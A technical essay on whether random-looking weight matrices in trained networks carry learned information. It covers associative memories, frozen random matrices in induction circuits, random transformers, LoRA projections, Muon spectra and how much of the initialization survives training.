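Rotation can make a network's weights and activations look almost Gaussian. In *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a random rotation reduced the kurtosis of a Llama 2 model's activations from above 200 in many layers to about 3, the Gaussian value. *QuIP#* (Tseng, Chee and colleagues, 2024) rotates each weight matrix on both sides, which makes its entries roughly Gaussian, and undoes the rotations when the model runs. In *PolarQuant* (2026), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between rotated language-model weights and a Gaussian was typically below 0.01. A gap of that size would be hard to see in a histogram, though a formal test on millions of entries could still detect it.

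*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 methods that transform a network in this way without changing its function. Most competitive research methods for 4-bit compression now begin with such a transform, although not always a rotation. Some released models use rotations, so a random-looking matrix in a published model may result from a deliberate rotation.

### Storing 20,000 pairs in a matrix

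Learned content can also come close to passing the Marchenko–Pastur test. An associative memory stores pairs of vectors in a single matrix. For each pair i, let eᵢ be the input vector and uᵢ the output vector. The outer product uᵢeᵢᵀ is a matrix that sends eᵢ to uᵢ if eᵢ has length 1, and sends anything orthogonal to eᵢ to zero. Adding up N of these gives

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

Take a square matrix of width m = 1,000, with N = 20,000 pairs of random unit vectors. To recall pair j, we multiply W by eⱼ and take the inner product of the result with every stored output vector. The highest score determines the answer. The correct output scores

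⟨uⱼ, Weⱼ⟩ = 1 + (the sum of ⟨uⱼ, uᵢ⟩⟨eᵢ, eⱼ⟩ over all other pairs i)

Each product in the sum has mean zero and variance 1/m², because both of its overlaps have variance 1/m. The noise therefore has standard deviation √N/m = 0.14. A wrong output scores about 0 on average, with a slightly larger standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of the 19,999 wrong scores is typically about 0.6, so the correct output usually has the highest score. If we treat the scores as independent Gaussians, the memory recalls about 99.7% of the pairs.

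Each entry of W is a sum of 20,000 small random products, so it is very nearly Gaussian. Rotating all the stored vectors doesn't change their distribution, so the singular vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. We can compare the singular values s with the Marchenko–Pastur law using their normalized second moment, which is the average of s⁴ divided by the square of the average of s². This ratio is 2 for a large square random matrix and 2 + m/N for this memory.

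| Property at width 1,000 | Random matrix | Memory with 20,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis of the entries | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Singular vectors | Random directions | Random directions |
| Normalized second moment | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Largest singular value, after rescaling | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Pairs recalled | 1 in 20,000, by chance | 99.7% |

The spectra differ slightly. At this width, the normalized second moment varies by only about 0.002 from one random matrix to another, so an exact test would easily distinguish 2.05 from 2. But the difference is much too small to notice in a typical plot, or after fitting the edges and variance to the data. The overlap test wouldn't help much either, because if all 20,000 inputs are equally common, the activations vary by similar amounts in every direction, leaving no dominant directions to find.

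*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that, with random vectors and a different output for each input, this construction can store on the order of m² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, and recall every one correctly. Its capacity is nearly proportional to the number of weights, whereas a matrix with orthogonal inputs and outputs can store only m pairs. Our example is slightly over the limit for perfect recall, which a rough calculation puts at m²/(8 ln N), or about 13,000 pairs.

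A network can learn such a memory. Nichani and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss function produces exactly this sum. They also trained matrices to store pairs using a more common loss, and the number of pairs a matrix could recall with at least 99% accuracy again grew like m², up to logarithmic factors.

A matrix can look close to noise even though anyone who has the stored vectors can read nearly everything in it. A test that ignores those vectors therefore can't show that a matrix stores no information. A better test would check whether the matrix sends known feature directions to outputs that later layers use, although it could cover only the features that researchers have already identified.

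It is unclear how much of a real language model works like this example. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat a transformer's MLP layers and its attention value and output matrices as associative memories, citing earlier work on how models store facts. They also measured the vectors for 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model and found average angles close to 90°, as expected for nearly random directions. Attention-output matrices are also the type that Staats and colleagues found closest to the Marchenko–Pastur law. This is a good reason not to assume that the random-looking parts of these matrices store nothing, though it doesn't show that they store facts.

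### What outliers show

Failing a test for noise is more informative than passing one. Chance can't plausibly explain a singular value of 3 in a square matrix of width 4,096 when the edge is at 2. Staats and colleagues found large overlaps between outliers and activation directions, which suggests that many outliers are connected to what the network processes.

An outlier is still not necessarily a feature. Adding 0.001 to every entry of a random matrix of this width shifts each entry by only 6% of its standard deviation, but it creates a singular value of about 4.3, which reflects only the entries' nonzero average. Small singular values can be outliers too, but only in non-square matrices, where the lower edge is above zero. Staats and colleagues found some of these small outliers in MLP layers, again with increased overlaps.

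Some researchers fit a power law to the whole upper tail of the squared singular values. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail, with more very large values. In *HTMuon*, Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that links heavier tails to better-trained networks. Thamm and colleagues are sceptical about the fits, and could reject a power law in six of the eight spectra they tested.

### Muon and flatter spectra

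Many large models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, are now trained with an optimizer called Muon. At each step, Muon takes a running average of the gradients for a matrix and sets all the singular values of that average to roughly 1, without changing the singular vectors. Every direction in the update then has about the same strength, so a few directions can't dominate as easily.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million parameters using either Muon or the more common optimizer Adam. They compared effective rank, which measures how many directions share a matrix's total squared size. It equals the number of singular values if they are all equal, and is lower if a few are much larger than the rest. Muon gave higher effective ranks in the value, output and MLP output matrices from early in training. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) also found higher effective ranks with Muon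 than with most other optimizers. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports more regular singular value distributions with Muon than with AdamW, a version of Adam, in a Llama model with half a billion parameters.

The effect isn't universal. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW caused a related measure of rank to collapse in a small language model, but Muon didn't. AdamW caused no such collapse in a small vision model.

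A large square random matrix has an effective rank of about 61% of its width, while a matrix with a completely flat spectrum has 100%. Muon could therefore flatten a matrix's spectrum towards the Marchenko–Pastur law or past it. A single Muon update has a nearly flat spectrum, but the sum of many unrelated updates would approach the law. For a sum of T independent random rotations, the normalized second moment is 2 − 1/T, which is 1.9 for ten rotations, close to the law's value of 2. Real updates are related to one another, so this shows only how a matrix made entirely of training updates could look random.

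Muon strengthens the weaker directions in an update, and researchers disagree about what those directions contain. Pang and colleagues argue that they are mostly noise. Their modified optimizer strengthens them less, and it improved on Muon in three small language models. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 28.80 to 27.88 in the smallest model, but only from 16.81 to 16.79 in the largest. Wang and colleagues argue that the weaker directions include rare facts. They trained models on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and the optimizer they compared it with both learned the common people well, but Muon learned the rare ones much better. Both explanations could be partly right, because a weak direction can contain rare facts as well as noise.

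Muon may also make the entry and singular-vector tests less useful. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies idealized versions of Muon and Adam in a simple attention model. If the token embeddings are rotated before training, Muon learns the same function with rotated weights, while Adam may learn a different function. Muon's updates therefore don't favor individual coordinates, so they are less likely to leave the unusual entries that these tests detect. Some coordinate patterns may remain in MLP layers, because nonlinearities such as the ReLU still act on individual neurons.

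For models trained with Muon, a lack of outliers is therefore weaker evidence that a matrix contains little learned structure, though a large outlier is still evidence of structure with any optimizer.

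## Networks that learn to use frozen random matrices

Training can build a working circuit around random matrices that it never changes. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues demonstrated this in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) by training a two-layer transformer with several of its matrices frozen at their random initial values. The model is small enough to write out in full, so we can see exactly how the learned matrices use the random ones' outputs.

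### The task and the model

Each training sequence has 256 characters from a vocabulary of 65. Most characters follow one another with the frequencies found in Shakespeare, but every sequence also has a few trigger characters, each with a partner that always comes next. If a is a trigger and b is its partner, then after the first "a b" the model should predict b after every later a. The partners are chosen afresh for each sequence, so the model can't store them in its weights and has to find them earlier in the sequence.

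Transformers do this with attention heads. At each position, a head scores the current position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. It multiplies the result by a value matrix and an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. A two-layer transformer with every weight trained predicted more than 99% of partners correctly when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer predicted about 55% correctly.

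The simplified model has a width of 128 and one head per layer. Bietti and colleagues froze the character vectors e(a), the position vectors p(t) and the output vectors u(a). They also froze the first head's value and output matrices, whose product we call R₁, and the second head's value matrix, R₂. They trained the second head's output matrix O₂, a linear layer that learns the ordinary letter frequencies, and the matrices K₁ and K₂, which set the two heads' attention scores.

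### The circuit, step by step

Suppose the sequence contains "a b" with b at position t, and ends with another a. Every position starts with the sum of its character vector and its position vector, so the stream at b starts as e(b) + p(t).

The first head copies the previous character. Its score for an earlier position is qᵀK₁h, where q is the stream vector at the current position and h the one at the earlier position. The matrix

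K₁ = the sum of p(t)p(t − 1)ᵀ over all positions t

gives a score near 1 when h comes from the position just before q, and near 0 otherwise. (Making K₁ larger concentrates the attention weights on the highest score.) The head then multiplies what it finds by R₁, so the stream at b becomes

e(b) + p(t) + R₁e(a) + R₁p(t − 1)

The vector R₁e(a) records that the previous character was a. It points in a new direction, nearly orthogonal to e(a) and to all the other original vectors. Bietti and colleagues call this "remapping".

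The second head works at the final a. Its matrix is

K₂ = the sum of e(j)(R₁e(j))ᵀ over all characters j

so it gives a high score to any position whose stream contains the remapped version of the current character. The current character is a, and the stream at b contains R₁e(a), so the head attends to b. It multiplies the stream there by R₂, which produces R₂e(b) along with some other terms. Finally,

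O₂ = the sum of u(j)(R₂e(j))ᵀ over all characters j

turns R₂e(b) into u(b), and the model predicts b.

All three learned matrices are associative memories of the kind described in the previous section, and two of them contain the frozen random matrices. We can take these out of the sums:

K₂ = (the sum of e(j)e(j)ᵀ) · R₁ᵀ and O₂ = (the sum of u(j)e(j)ᵀ) · R₂ᵀ

K₂ therefore works only with the R₁ it was trained with, because another random matrix would send a to a direction that K₂ doesn't match. Like the memory with 20,000 pairs, K₂ would look fairly random in a histogram, but at most 65 of its 128 singular values can be above zero.

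### How the random matrix gets into the learned one

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is a sum of outer products, each combining an error at the matrix's output with the matrix's input. The input to O₂ has always passed through R₂, so it has the form R₂z for some vector z. If the error is d, the update is proportional to

d(R₂z)ᵀ = dzᵀR₂ᵀ

Every gradient update to O₂ therefore contains the factor R₂ᵀ, whatever the data, so training doesn't have to discover the random matrix or search for a way to decode it. The data determine the other factor, which links each character to the right output.

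Bietti and colleagues prove that in an idealized setting, one gradient step each on O₂, K₂ and K₁, in that order, is enough to produce the whole circuit. Their experiments suggest a similar order. When they held O₂ at its initial value, training K₁ and K₂ achieved nothing. O₂ could learn the right associations by itself while attention was still spread almost evenly over the sequence. However, the model's predictions stayed poor until the heads learned where to attend.

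### Why remapping helps

Remapping the previous character with R₁ keeps it separate from the current one. If R₁ were the identity matrix, the first head would copy e(a) unchanged, and the stream at b would contain e(b) + e(a). The streams at the earlier a and at the final position would also contain e(a), so a head that matched on e(a) would give all three positions similar scores and copy a mixture of their contents. Even if it attended only to b, it would copy both e(b) and e(a), and O₂ could not distinguish the character to predict from the other one.

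With a random R₁, only the position after an earlier a contains R₁e(a). The second head can find that position, and O₂ can then read R₂e(b) with little interference from R₂R₁e(a). Any matrix that moved the characters to unused directions would also work, but a random one needs no training.

The stream must hold 707 directions in only 128 dimensions: 65 character vectors, 256 position vectors, a remapped copy of each of these, and 65 output vectors. The character vectors alone could have been exactly orthogonal, but all 707 cannot be. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√128, or 0.088.

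Only four of them are active at b after the first head runs. If we read R₁e(a) with a matched probe, e(b) and p(t) each add 1/128 to the variance of the interference. R₁p(t − 1) adds 3/128 because it has passed through the same two random matrices as the probe. The typical interference is therefore √(5/128) ≈ 0.20, compared with a signal of about 1. The signal varies by a similar amount from character to character, since random maps of this width preserve lengths only roughly.

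### Did the trained model use this circuit?

The formulas for K₁, K₂ and O₂ describe a possible solution, so Bietti and colleagues checked whether training had produced it by testing how many of the expected pairs each trained matrix could recall. The matrices had learned most of them, and the model predicted the partners with near-perfect accuracy when it was trained on those predictions alone. Some associations were weaker, especially those for rare characters and late positions.

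Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, traced the weakness at late positions to the position vectors. In the idealized analysis, the strength of K₁'s link between position t and the previous position falls roughly as 1/t. If the model instead represents how far back a character is, the link is equally strong at every position. This change does not alter the random remapping.

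### The same kind of matrix, tested two ways

Bietti and colleagues also analyse an ordinary trained matrix that starts at a random W₀. After training it has the form

W = α₀W₀ + the sum of αᵢⱼu(j)e(i)ᵀ over all pairs i, j

They remark that W₀ has little effect. For an input-output pair in a wide layer, ⟨u(j), W₀e(i)⟩ is close to zero, while the same product with the learned part in place of W₀ is about αᵢⱼ.

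R₂ is a random matrix of the same kind, and it fails the same test. At width 128, ⟨u(b), R₂e(b)⟩ is typically about 0.09 in size, no larger than for a pair of unrelated characters. Yet the circuit needs R₂. If we set it to zero, the second head has no output and the circuit stops working, so a low score on this test doesn't show that a matrix is inert.

The test compares a matrix's output with directions chosen in advance. It is a fair test of W₀ in the remark's setting, where the output vectors read W directly and no later matrix has learned to read the directions that W₀ produces. In the circuit, however, O₂ has learned to read the directions that R₂ produces. Testing R₂ against its own output directions R₂e(b) would give a score near 1, but this would prove very little, because any random matrix passes such a test. The evidence that the model uses R₂ is that O₂ matches those directions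 and that there is no other route through the second head.

Bietti and colleagues froze these matrices, so their experiment shows that a network can learn to rely on random matrices when it has no alternative. They also trained a more realistic version with a nonlinear layer, normalization and no frozen weights, and the same memory tests gave similar results. Those tests used the current values of the trained matrices, so they can't show how much of the remapping still came from the random initialization.

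### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the token and position embeddings at the input and the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vectors into predictions. All the attention and MLP layers between them kept their random initial weights. For one of the tasks, a two-layer model of width 1,024 had about 204,000 trainable weights and 25 million frozen ones.

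They tested four tasks:

- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that belongs to a given marker in a list of up to 30 marker-value pairs
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Unembedding only | Embeddings only | Everything trained |
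|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Marker lookup | 100% | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Parentheses | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

(Zhong and Andreas suspect that poorly chosen training settings explain the fully trained model's 92.3% on parentheses.)

Training only the unembedding most closely matches the earlier question of what a linear reader can recover from random layers. It failed badly on three of the four tasks. A random network may preserve the identity of its input tokens, but one more matrix usually isn't enough to extract the answer to a problem. Training only the embeddings solved three tasks. On modular addition, it reached 68.3% accuracy on the training examples but almost zero on new ones. When Zhong and Andreas froze the position embeddings and trained the rest, accuracy on ten-digit addition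 fell to 48.5%.

The trained embeddings don't satisfy the independence condition of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, because training fits them to the random layers. Zhong and Andreas found that the embeddings steer the activations into a small part of the space where the random layers already compute something close to the right function. On modular addition, the ten strongest directions in the first layer's output accounted for 64% of the variance, compared with 22% in the fully trained model. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%, so the useful subspace was spread over many neurons. On the lookup task, one head attended from each value to its marker and the next from the query to the matching value, much as in an induction head.

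This makes width very important, because a wide random network has many more subspaces to choose from than a narrow one. At width 16, the same method scored only 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained model of that width scored 97.2%.

### Where random layers fall behind

A task that needs many dimensions at once is much harder for a random transformer. Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers of width 512 to imitate smaller transformers. The error rose sharply as the width of the target increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32.

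The gap was larger on memorization. The models had to learn 262,144 arbitrary associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third. A fully trained model of width 128 learned 80.5% of them, and the random model learned 4.5%. The random model had fewer trainable weights and also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

They also trained models on simple children's stories. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. Its loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training, so its perplexity was about 14 instead of 4. A fully trained model of width 32 did about as well as the random one of width 512, using less than a tenth as many trainable weights. Adding more random layers made the results slightly worse.

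Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, connect the trouble with depth to the tendency of random layers to make different inputs more alike. They froze one component at a time to find out which ones need training. In one version, they froze only the query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores. Bietti and colleagues did nearly the reverse, training the attention scores and freezing most of the matrices that carry the content.

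With frozen queries and keys, the model still formed induction heads. It scored 97.0% on a lookup task and 96.7% on a task that requires several lookups in a row, while the standard model scored 100% and nearly 100%. The output of a frozen query or key matrix still depends on its input, so the trained layers before it can learn to produce vectors that have high attention scores with each other. Dong and colleagues also tested a model with random attention weights that did not depend on the input. It scored 11.2% and 48.6% on the same tasks.

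Freezing the queries and keys raised log perplexity from 2.78 to 3.07 on Wikipedia articles and from 3.05 to 3.16 on educational web pages, which means perplexity rose by about 34% and 12%. This harmed language modelling much less than freezing every layer did in Zhong and Andreas's experiments, though the datasets and models differ.

Freezing the MLP layers instead left both lookup tasks almost unaffected but badly damaged memorization. In a test where the standard model memorized every association, the model with frozen MLPs learned 19% of them and the model with frozen queries and keys learned 69%. A random matrix can pass on what a later layer needs for a lookup, but the network has to store facts in trainable weights.

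### Random projections in low-rank fine-tuning

Random projections also appear in a common way of adapting large pretrained models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a pretrained matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + BA

A maps the layer's n inputs to r numbers, where r is small, and B maps those r numbers to the m outputs. Training usually starts with a random A and B equal to zero, so the correction has no effect at first.

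In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024), Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues found that A hardly needs training. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa several times and found that the trained versions of A were similar when they started from the same random values, even if the tasks were different, but not when they started from different values, even if the task was the same. The trained B depended on the task. In experiments with several language and image models, freezing A at a random value and training only B worked about as well as training both, with roughly half as many trainable weights. *IPA* (2025) also compared adapters that shared a random start but learned different tasks, and concluded that the trained A acts mainly as a random projector.

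The learned B reads the random projection in the same way that O₂ reads R₂. Suppose the layer is linear, the correction we want is a matrix D, and the inputs have mean zero and covariance S. Zhu and colleagues show that for a frozen A with orthonormal rows, the best choice is

B = DSAᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹

Once again the learned matrix contains the transpose of the random one.

Freezing B and training A works much worse than the reverse. A frozen random B restricts the correction to r random output directions, so on average it can remove only a fraction r/m of the squared error, or 0.2% at r = 8 and m = 4,096. Freezing A instead limits which inputs the correction can respond to, but this may add no error. If all the inputs lie in a subspace of at most r dimensions, a random A almost certainly keeps them distinct, and B can undo the projection exactly.

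The advantage depends on this redundancy in the inputs. If the inputs were spread evenly over all n dimensions, then by the formula for B, freezing A would also remove only r/n of the error on average. The success of a frozen A is therefore evidence about fine-tuning data as well as about random projections.

The matrix A is also not a faithful channel for the features of a large model. With 50 active features and r = 8, a matched probe's typical interference would be √(50/8) = 2.5 times the strength of a feature. The correction can still work because it needs only a little information about the input, and W₀ still carries the rest. A random A may not be the best choice. *IPA* proposes training the projection beforehand so that a second matrix can reconstruct the input from the projection's output.

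### Random starts in matrices that do train

In ordinary training, no matrix is frozen, but a learned matrix can still depend on its neighbour's random start. Bietti and colleagues give an example with two matrices in a row, such as a head's value and output matrices. Call them V and U, with random starts V₀ and U₀, and suppose that their product should send each input xᵢ to an output yᵢ. A single gradient step on each matrix gives approximately

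U = U₀ + the sum of yᵢ(V₀xᵢ)ᵀ and V = V₀ + the sum of (U₀ᵀyᵢ)xᵢᵀ

Multiplying these out gives four terms. U₀V₀ is random and scores close to zero on the stored pairs. The learned part of U times V₀ supplies half of the correct association, and U₀ times the learned part of V supplies the other half. The product of the two learned parts contributes almost nothing, because V₀xᵢ and U₀ᵀyᵢ are nearly orthogonal. At this stage, the learned parts can't produce the correct associations without the random ones. This dependence weakens with more training, because later steps also align the two learned parts with each other.

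Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2024), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found a lasting trace of the random start in image classifiers trained to the end. They model each trained matrix as

W = GC^(1/2)

where G is a matrix of independent Gaussians and C is the covariance of the weights, which describes how strongly the neurons respond to each input direction. Training changes C. If v is one of the main directions of C, the trained matrix sends it to approximately aGv, where a is the factor by which training has amplified that direction. The output direction Gv is nearly the same as before training. This is remapping again: learning selects which inputs to transmit, and the random start determines where they go.

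To test the model, Guth and colleagues replaced the weights in every learned layer of a trained classifier, keeping the learned covariances but drawing a new random G for each layer. This can work because the inner products between activation vectors are averages over many neurons, so two wide layers drawn from the same distribution give nearly the same inner products. Their activations then differ by little more than a rotation. After drawing each layer, the researchers calculated that rotation from the training images and applied it to the next layer's covariance, so that its new weights would match the rotated activations.

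The original network classified 92% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The redrawn network reached 85%, or 89% after the researchers retrained its final classifier. No weight in the redrawn layers came from the original, so the particular random values matter little as long as each layer matches the one before it. The score is weaker evidence for the learned covariances, because Guth and colleagues note that although most comparable methods without learned layers stay below 83%, one reaches 90%.

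The match also depends on the network's design, its width and the dataset. These networks use fixed filters to detect patterns across the image, and training changes only how the filters' outputs are combined. The redrawn networks did worse when they were narrower, and the Gaussian model was inadequate at practical widths on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of photographs.

In a further experiment on a smaller network of width 128, Guth and colleagues kept only the strongest input directions in a layer's weight covariance and dropped the rest, whose eigenvalues followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. About 30 directions were enough to preserve the accuracy, so classification did not need the noise-like part of the spectrum. The random initialization still determined where the layer mapped those 30 directions.

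## From "can carry" to "does carry": the argument premise by premise

The experiments with frozen layers forced features to pass through random weights. In ordinary training every matrix can change, and features may have other routes. The case against discarding random-looking weights in an ordinary network therefore takes four steps:

1. A random matrix can carry many sparse features to a later reader.
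2. Trained networks contain noise-like components of this kind.
3. Later layers read the features that these components carry.
4. Removing the components can therefore remove part of what the network does.

Only the first step is a theorem, and it requires a layer wide enough for the number of active features and the type of reader, and features that do not depend on the matrix. The next two steps are claims about trained networks and need evidence. The conclusion follows only if the network's output depends on the features and no other route supplies them. It is also weak, since a single network could make it true. Someone choosing an interpretability method needs to know how often it happens.

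### How much of the random start survives

With weight decay, AdamW changes each weight in two ways at every step. It multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, and it adds an update based on recent gradients. After T steps, the final weight still contains its initial value, multiplied by

(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ exp(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

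*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) treats trained weights as a moving average of the updates, in which old contributions fade. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. With η = 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, which gives the 5% mentioned earlier. But most schedules lower the learning rate during training. If it averages half of 0.0003, the exponent is −1.5 and about 22% of each initial weight remains. If the trained matrix has the same sum of squared entries as the initial one, that 22% accounts for only 5% of the sum.

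The share of the initial weights that remains after training depends heavily on the training settings. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained every model size for 143,000 steps but used lower learning rates for larger models. The learning rate averaged about 52% of its peak. With λ = 0.1, the formula implies that about 1% of the initial weights remain at 160 million parameters, 11% at 410 million, 23% at 1.4 billion and 41% at 12 billion. With λ = 0.01, the 160-million-parameter model would keep 64%.

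Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed this shrinkage in the padding rows of Pythia's embedding matrix. These rows never appear in the training data, so only weight decay changes them. In three models with 160 million parameters, the cosine similarity between each padding row's value after the first step and its final value was above 0.999999997. The rows had shrunk without changing direction. These random weights survived training but carry no information, because no input uses them.

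Weights that do receive gradients move much further. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured one MLP layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained at a constant learning rate of 0.0003. The results imply that over about 25,000 steps, a typical weight moved by 0.03 early in training and by 0.014 late. For comparison, Sakai and Ichikawa used an initial standard deviation of 0.02 in their larger models. Updates can therefore outweigh the initial values well before decay removes them. Over the whole OpenCoder run of about 485,000 steps, decay with λ = 0.1 would leave less than a millionth of each weight's initial value.

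Sakai and Ichikawa found that most weights keep their initial signs, which seems to conflict with this, but their training runs were much shorter. They tested sign changes over 5,000 steps on an artificial language task. Their runs with up to 12.9 billion parameters lasted 1,000 steps with λ = 0.01, enough for weight decay to shrink the initial weights by only 0.3%.

Comparing the signs of initial and final weights could still provide a simple test of whether the initial weights survive longer runs. If the two sets of weights are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, their signs match with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. That is 57% for ρ = 0.22 and 52% for ρ = 0.05, and both are easy to distinguish from 50% across millions of weights. Biderman and colleagues released the initial weights of every Pythia model, so researchers can run this test, but they need to check the files first. In the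 three models that Tang and colleagues examined, the random weights saved at step 0 had been replaced by step 1, so a comparison with step 0 would wrongly suggest that nothing survived.

In small image networks, the random initial weights can persist much longer. In *Effect of the initial configuration of weights*, Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020) set the initial weights between two hidden layers to zero, except for those forming the letter "a". In a network with 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the training data with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

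The optimizer strongly affects how much a network's initialization matters after training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers from initial weights of different overall sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points depending on the initial size. With Adam, AdamW or Muon, it varied by 4 to 5 points. Weight decay also reduced the spread under SGD, to 17.4 points when λ times the summed learning rates was 0.94 and to less than one point when it was 4.7. The language-model example above, at 1.5 to 3, lies between these values. But this experiment measures whether the initial size still affects accuracy, so it can't show how much of a particular random matrix survives.

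### Traces that outlast the initial values

A network may keep traces of its initial weights even after the original values have faded, because early updates depend on those weights and later updates build on the early ones. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) initialized some of a small language model's word embeddings with visual vectors instead of random ones. After training on 100 million words, the cosine similarity between an embedding and its starting value had fallen to about 0.15. The pairwise similarities among the embeddings still had a correlation of 0.31 with those among the visual vectors, compared with 0.10 in a model without the visual initialization.

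Tang and colleagues found a behavioural trace in Pythia-160M. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, then trained a "student" model on number sequences the teacher had written. When the two had the same initial weights but had seen their original training data in different orders, 47% of runs produced a student that named the animal more often than every control model did. This fell to 19% when the initial weights also differed. In OLMo, a second family of models, the figure was 37% for pairs originally trained on different texts, whether or not their initial weights matched.

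Other evidence on language models is also mixed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used token preferences inherited from random initialization to distinguish trained models that differed only in that initialization. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) followed models up to a trillion training tokens and found that the initial weights gradually influenced their output less. These traces show that initialization affected the trained models, but a model could have them without using any of its original random weights as a channel.

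Noise-like components can also come from learning, as in the learned memory with 20,000 pairs. The theorems about random projections don't cover such a matrix if its entries depend on the features, but they aren't needed to show that it has a function, because it stores the pairs. Random fluctuations from small training batches can look the same but have no function. The claim that trained networks contain noise-like components is therefore well supported, but the share of those components that could act as channels is unknown.

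### Does a later layer read the random part?

A large random part may survive training even if the network uses only the small learned changes, because a network can learn a strong new connection without changing any weight much. In a layer of width m, training can send one unit input direction to one unit output direction by adding a matrix whose entries are about 1/m in size, while the entries of a random matrix are about 1/√m. At width 4,096, each entry changes by less than 2% of its typical size. For this reason, *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) scales updates by their largest singular value instead of the size of their entries.

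In a transformer, the residual stream provides another route, because a feature written earlier keeps its original direction. A block with a random matrix may add a second copy of the feature in a new direction. The second copy is interference for a later layer that reads only the original direction.

Suppose that 50 features are active at width 4,096. A full-strength random copy of the stream raises the typical error in reading an original direction from 0.11 to 0.16. If the random part has decayed to 22% of full strength, the error is only 0.113. Removing it would then improve accuracy very little, so it may persist through training because it does almost no harm. A reader that relied on the faded copy alone would receive a signal of 0.22 against interference of about 0.11 from the stream. At 5%, the signal would be less than half the interference.

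Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, provide the most direct evidence that networks can depend on their original random values. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify handwritten digits, then changed one layer at a time without retraining the rest. Resetting any layer except the first to its initial values did little harm. Replacing any layer's values with new random ones reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

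The layers that tolerated a reset evidently worked with their original random weights, but not with other random weights of the same kind. The surrounding layers had adapted to those particular values. This network has no bypass, however, so every feature had to pass through each layer, much as in the experiments with frozen matrices.

Zhang and colleagues got a different result with residual networks, in which a connection carries the input around each block. Blocks that tolerated a reset also tolerated fresh random values. The researchers suggest that the bypass dominates in those blocks. If so, the particular random weights in them matter little. We would expect the same wherever a transformer's residual stream carries the features on its own.

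The trained parts of a network can benefit from random blocks even when a bypass is available. Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks on ImageNet with most blocks frozen at random values, and compared them with a network that left those blocks out. The network without the blocks had an error rate of 41.5%. Including the frozen blocks raised the error rate to 44.4% in a 50-layer network but lowered it to 35.8% in a 152-layer one.

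The directions a later layer uses can also change during training. Wilam identified the neurons in OpenCoder that responded most to each of 169 pieces of Python grammar, and removed them for the 16 pieces where the effect on prediction was measurable. At the end of training, removing these neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing equally many random neurons. Removing the neurons that had responded most at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 more, a difference Wilam could not distinguish from zero. Linear probes could still identify the grammar with a median accuracy of at least 99.8%. So a later layer may depend on certain random directions early in training and stop using them by the end.

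### Does a random matrix need an explanation?

One objection to keeping random weights in an explanation is that a random matrix computes nothing. It adds no information about the input, and a short phrase such as "a fixed remapping" describes it. A random seed and a few lines of code can reproduce every entry.

This is a fair description of a linear random matrix on its own, but later weights may be impossible to interpret without it. In the circuit that Bietti and colleagues trained, one learned matrix matches identical characters and contains the transpose of a frozen random matrix as a factor. The learned matrix also looks random unless you know the frozen one and can divide it out, which leaves a simple matching rule.

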